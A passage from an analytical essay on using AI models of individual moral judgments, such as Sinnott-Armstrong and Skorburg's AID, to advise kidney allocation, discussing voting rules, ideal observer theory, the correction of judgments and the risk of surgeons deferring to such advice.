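With a margin this small, A could have won most of the responses even if most participants usually chose B. Suppose 25 of the 52 participants chose A 91 percent of the time, and the other 27 chose B 82 percent of the time. These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce both published figures.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on important matters should not rest on surveys that don't test whether participants' judgments change over time. That rules out Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange survey as a basis for policy, because each participant judged each pair only once. Pooling judgments would smooth out some of this instability, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that it can also dilute minority opinions.

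Separate models are therefore useful for giving advice, but they do not prevent minorities from being outvoted. A kidney exchange needs a single policy, and once it combines the models to produce one, some people can lose every dispute.

### Choosing a voting rule

Social choice theory, the study of rules for turning individual preferences into a group decision, deals with exactly this problem. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use it when people give conflicting feedback. Sinnott-Armstrong is not a co-author, and the paper is mainly about language models, which companies train partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. But its example of 23 voters ranking three options applies just as well to three kidney patients:

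| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules would each give the kidney to a different patient. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, who has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method compares the patients two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the method drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first.

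This does not contradict Noothigattu and colleagues' proof that most voting rules agree. The rules agree in their system because averaging people's weights has already given each option a single score, and ranking options by score cannot produce a cycle. The decision to average the weights therefore matters more than the choice of voting rule.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a similar point about aggregation in general in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue, against Conitzer and colleagues, that combining people's judgments relocates moral choices rather than avoiding them, because somebody still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their judgments and which procedure to use. The 60/40 example supports them, since whether the 40 percent ever win a dispute depends on a choice between voting and averaging, which nobody in the survey made.

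This criticism is partly unfair to Conitzer and colleagues, who ask the same questions themselves, including who should give feedback and whether everyone's should count equally. They also ask whether someone could abuse "corrections" of people's answers to remove inconvenient ones, which is a fair question about AID too. But they expect social choice theory to supply much of the answer. The theory can prove that a rule has or lacks some property. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties. The theory can't settle which properties matter most when patients compete for a kidney, because that is an ethical question.

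Baum and Slavkovik would keep aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge. They also think some decisions should not go to a vote. Here they follow the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that individuals should have the final say over certain matters. In a medical triage tool, for instance, a doctor might be able to block a decision. An equivalent protection for minorities among the patients would be a rule that no group's chance of a kidney may fall below some minimum, regardless of the survey results.

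Sinnott-Armstrong's group has not claimed to have solved this problem. In 2017, Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledged that whose preferences should count, and under which voting rule, was still an open question. AID has one advantage here because it keeps a model of each person. Before adopting a rule, a hospital could use these models to calculate how often each group of respondents would get its way and which patients would lose. A single pooled model, like the one in Freedman and colleagues' simulation, lacks the information needed to do this.

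## The surgeon at 3 a.m.: predicting a judgment and justifying it

A kidney transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to look at their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Every minute he spent thinking lowered the chance that the transplant would work.

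Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give such a surgeon a model trained on his own judgments in hundreds of choices between patients. He would form an opinion first and then run the model, which predicts what he would say if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. He would still make the decision. But even if the model predicted his judgment perfectly, that judgment could still be wrong.

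### Why an accurate prediction is not enough

The model predicts what the surgeon would judge under better conditions, but that doesn't settle who should get the kidney. People can be rested, informed and sincere and still be wrong about morality. A model trained on the judgments of a 19th-century slaveholder might predict his opinions perfectly, and they would still be terrible opinions. More data could make the predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't show that the predicted judgments are right.

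Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, press this objection against Delphi, the model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. They accept that such a model might describe what a particular population thought at a particular time. But Delphi judges acts wrong or acceptable instead of describing people's opinions of them. In their view, this treats the average opinion as the correct one. They add that societies revise their moral views through argument, as with slavery and homosexuality, and that a model of existing opinions gives people no way to argue back.

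This criticism applies less to AID than to Delphi. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they are not trying to build an AI that tells people what is really moral, and the surgeon can inspect the features behind a prediction and disagree with them. But when he consults the model at 3 a.m., he wants to know who should get the kidney, and a prediction of his own judgment is useful only if it bears on that question.

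Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, think that people's moral intuitions can count as evidence, but only after two checks. In the case of self-driving cars, they would first drop public answers that depend on the wording of a question or on a passing mood, which is close to AID's correction step. Because even considered and widely shared judgments can be mistaken, they would then test the remaining preferences against the main ethical theories, which AID does not do.

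Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, applies the method to ventilators and transplants. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old need the same organ. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total benefit, favours the 20-year-old, who will probably live longer with it. So does contractualism, which is based on what people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be. Because both theories support the public's preference for the young, it passes the method's test. Now suppose the patients are 35 and 50 and would each gain 20 years. Utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer either, but in a survey about ventilators the public still strongly favoured the younger patient. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient may deserve more because he has had less life so far. AID would only record that people give weight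 to age, whereas this method tests whether they have a good reason to.

The second check has its own weakness, because someone must decide which theories to use. Savulescu and colleagues would use those that moral philosophers take seriously and favour policies that several of those theories support. This is better than having to pick one theory, but whether a preference passes could still depend on which theories are on the list. Savulescu and colleagues also point out that the theories rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions about cases. Savulescu admits that when a theory conflicts with a popular intuition, it is not clear which to revise.

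### The ideal observer as a witness

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg base their reply on ideal observer theory, which the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in 1951. In Firth's strong version, calling an act wrong means that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. If that were true, a perfect model of an ideal observer could never be mistaken about morality. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only a weaker version, in which the observer's disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong but does not make it wrong. Similarly, a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but doesn't cause it, and the reading is sometimes inaccurate.

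This answers the simple form of the objection, since evidence does not have to be proof, but it makes the reply depend on how good the evidence is. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plausibly argue that an ideal observer should know what is wrong if anyone does. But the model represents a particular surgeon with some of his errors removed, not an ideal observer. Correcting the slaveholder's false beliefs about the people he enslaved might have changed his mind, but he might also have kept his slaves because it suited him and found another justification.

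Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare corrected moral judgments to a speaker's competence in a language, as opposed to what the speaker says when tired or distracted. The comparison fits the groggy surgeon well, but correcting someone's slips leaves open whether their morality is itself mistaken, a question that makes no sense to ask about English grammar.

How much should the model's answer change the surgeon's mind? According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, he should be more confident if the model agrees with him than if it disagrees. If it disagrees, he has reason to think again and to consult the hospital's ethics committee if there is time. The size of the effect depends on whether he and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 such nights the surgeon picks the wrong one of two patients 20 times and the model does so 15 times:

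| | Mistakes are unrelated | Model shares half of the surgeon's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Only the surgeon right | 12 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 17 | 10 |
| Chance that the surgeon is right when they agree | 96% | 88% |
| Chance that the surgeon is right when they disagree | 41% | 33% |

The second column is more realistic because the model learned from the surgeon. Its agreement should therefore reassure him less than it seems to, and its disagreement should worry him more. The model will be good at catching slips from exhaustion, because his calmer judgments don't contain them, but bad at catching a lifelong prejudice unless the corrections remove it.

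### Can anyone test the corrections?

The idea of predicting what people would think if they knew more comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), he argued that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were better informed. He repeated the point in a 1976 dissent, and it became known as the Marshall Hypothesis. Researchers can test it by giving people information about the death penalty and seeing whether their support for it falls. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed the hypothesis in 1976.

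That is the only test they cite, and it gives AID limited support. It concerns one policy, and a shift in opinion after reading some facts does not show that the new opinion is better. The result may also depend on which facts people read. Facts about wrongful convictions might reduce support for executions, while facts about the victims' suffering might increase it. Someone who supports executions as a deterrent might change their mind on learning that executions don't deter murder, but someone who thinks murderers deserve to die might not.

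AID's proposed experiments would likewise vary what participants know about kidney patients, and also how many features they must consider. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reason that if a participant gives a feature great weight when considering nine features but not when considering three, the extra features may have confused him. The model could then predict what he would say about a simpler case.

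They concede that confusion may be hard to tell from sensitivity to context. An interview by Keswani and colleagues shows how serious this problem is. The participant gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the two patients in the first were closer in number of dependents and expected years of life. This is a sensible way to break a near-tie. But an experiment that recorded only the choices would find that the weight changed with the patients' other features, and a confused person's answers would look the same.

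Choosing the corrections also takes moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that an informed judgment is better if the new information is relevant and the participant sees it as relevant. But someone has to decide whether it is relevant that a patient began drinking after the death of a child. They also want to remove the influence of excessive emotion, and someone has to decide how much is excessive. They count the surgeon's liking for some patients as a distortion, which seems right, but a surgeon who has treated a patient for ten years and promised to do everything possible might call it loyalty.

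As with prejudice, they defend these standards by arguing that people already accept them, since people criticise others for ignorance and bias. But two people who both condemn bias can still disagree about whether the surgeon's loyalty is a bias.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, raise a related problem for a similar proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, in which an AI advises users according to the moral values they give it. Drawing on moral psychology, they argue that there is no moment when people are free of bias and can enter their "true" values, because people partly construct their values as situations arise. AID does not need such a moment, since it estimates the effect of an error by comparing answers given under different conditions. But researchers still have to decide which conditions are better. This is easy for fatigue and missing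 charts, so AID is most convincing in the case Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg used to introduce it.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also predict the surgeon's choices correctly but get his reasons wrong. Keswani and colleagues, a team that includes Sinnott-Armstrong, asked their 20 American interviewees about a hard case from the stability study. Patient A had a dependent and had waited longer, but would gain only 10 years, while patient B would gain 20. One participant chose A because A had waited longer, after deciding that everything else cancelled out. Another chose A because ten more years might let a child grow up before losing a parent. A model that explained both choices by waiting time would predict them correctly but misidentify the second participant's reason. If B had waited longer instead, the first participant's reason would favour B, while the second's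 would still favour A.

Past drinking, like obesity, can count against a patient for different reasons. Some participants thought that a heavy drinker might not look after the new kidney, and others blamed the patient for the disease. Ten years of sobriety removes most of the first reason but none of the second. The patient is also owed a different explanation in each case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the features in a model correspond to a person's reasons "at least sometimes".

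The other interview results make the surgeon's model look harder to build. Besides the 10 participants who used thresholds or other non-linear rules, six were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their opinions as they talked. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to count them as a sign of quality of life. If researchers treat such a change as noise in survey data, they will discard what may be a better judgment. Keswani and colleagues recommend adding short interviews to surveys, which seems wise, although the reasons people give are not always the ones behind their judgments.

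Research on language models has the same gap. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgments of crowdworkers. Only 33 asked for justifications. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, so it would not be good at arithmetic.

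Kilov and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning as well. Six language models and a group of ordinary people had to identify what mattered in a situation, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Hundreds of raters then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the people on all five tasks. GPT-4o's score for identifying what mattered implies that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 percent of the time.

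The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies that raters would prefer its answer only about 41 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. But the older scenarios still don't test the hardest part of the task, identifying the morally relevant facts, because those had already been picked out.

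AID does this too, since its model weighs only features that people have already picked out. If something unusual about tonight's patient matters, the surgeon has to notice it himself.

The original objection still applies to these experiments. The raters were members of the public, so a high score shows only that people found the reasoning good. Professional philosophers in the second experiment scored no better than anyone else. Either they reason no better about everyday dilemmas, or the raters could not recognize better reasoning.

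### Does it help that the surgeon decides?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not want to replace doctors in the foreseeable future. The model advises, and the surgeon can ignore it. This fits what Keswani and colleagues found in interviews, where 17 of 20 participants favoured cautious use of AI with a lot of human oversight. But the surgeon can guard against bad advice only if he can recognise it.

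An experiment by Sinnott-Armstrong's own group suggests that this is difficult. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Conitzer and colleagues (2020) gave participants random assessments of their moral priorities and told them that an AI had made them. According to a poster by Chan and colleagues, participants first answered 14 questions about who deserves a kidney. Some then read that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents, others read the reverse, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then chose between patients in 20 pairs. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy.

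Chan and colleagues call this only "some evidence", and the participants were not surgeons choosing between real patients. But the false feedback was a statement about the participants' own values, which is close to what AID would provide. If a mistaken model can shift the surgeon's judgments towards its prediction, it will seem more accurate than it is. If researchers later retrain it on those judgments, they will reinforce its mistake by treating it as the surgeon's own opinion.

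Two details make the result less damaging. In a second study with 369 participants, the assessments had a stronger effect when they were attributed to expert psychologists, so a colleague or an ethics committee might sway the surgeon just as easily. The participants also saw the feedback before they judged any patients, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon who decides first. Hospitals could require that order and record his first choice. The record would show how often the model changed his mind and would give researchers training data that the model had not influenced.

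Over the years, the surgeon might also stop thinking for himself. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite Stephen Cave and three co-authors, who warned in 2019 that relying on a moral AI could erode people's skill at moral judgment and that its mistakes would be hard to detect. Liu and colleagues have the same fear about Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, because a user only has to decide whether to follow it. One person interviewed by Keswani and colleagues found this attractive because the computer could do "the cold math" and the interviewee could follow it without feeling guilty.

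Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that these dangers are overblown, that designers can reduce them, and that fewer moral mistakes would outweigh them. They offer no evidence for this, only a comparison with drivers, who sensibly trust GPS even when it contradicts their instincts. The comparison is weaker than it looks because drivers find out when GPS sends them to the wrong street. A surgeon who gives the kidney to the wrong patient will probably see that patient recover, and nothing that happens afterwards will show him that he should have chosen someone else.
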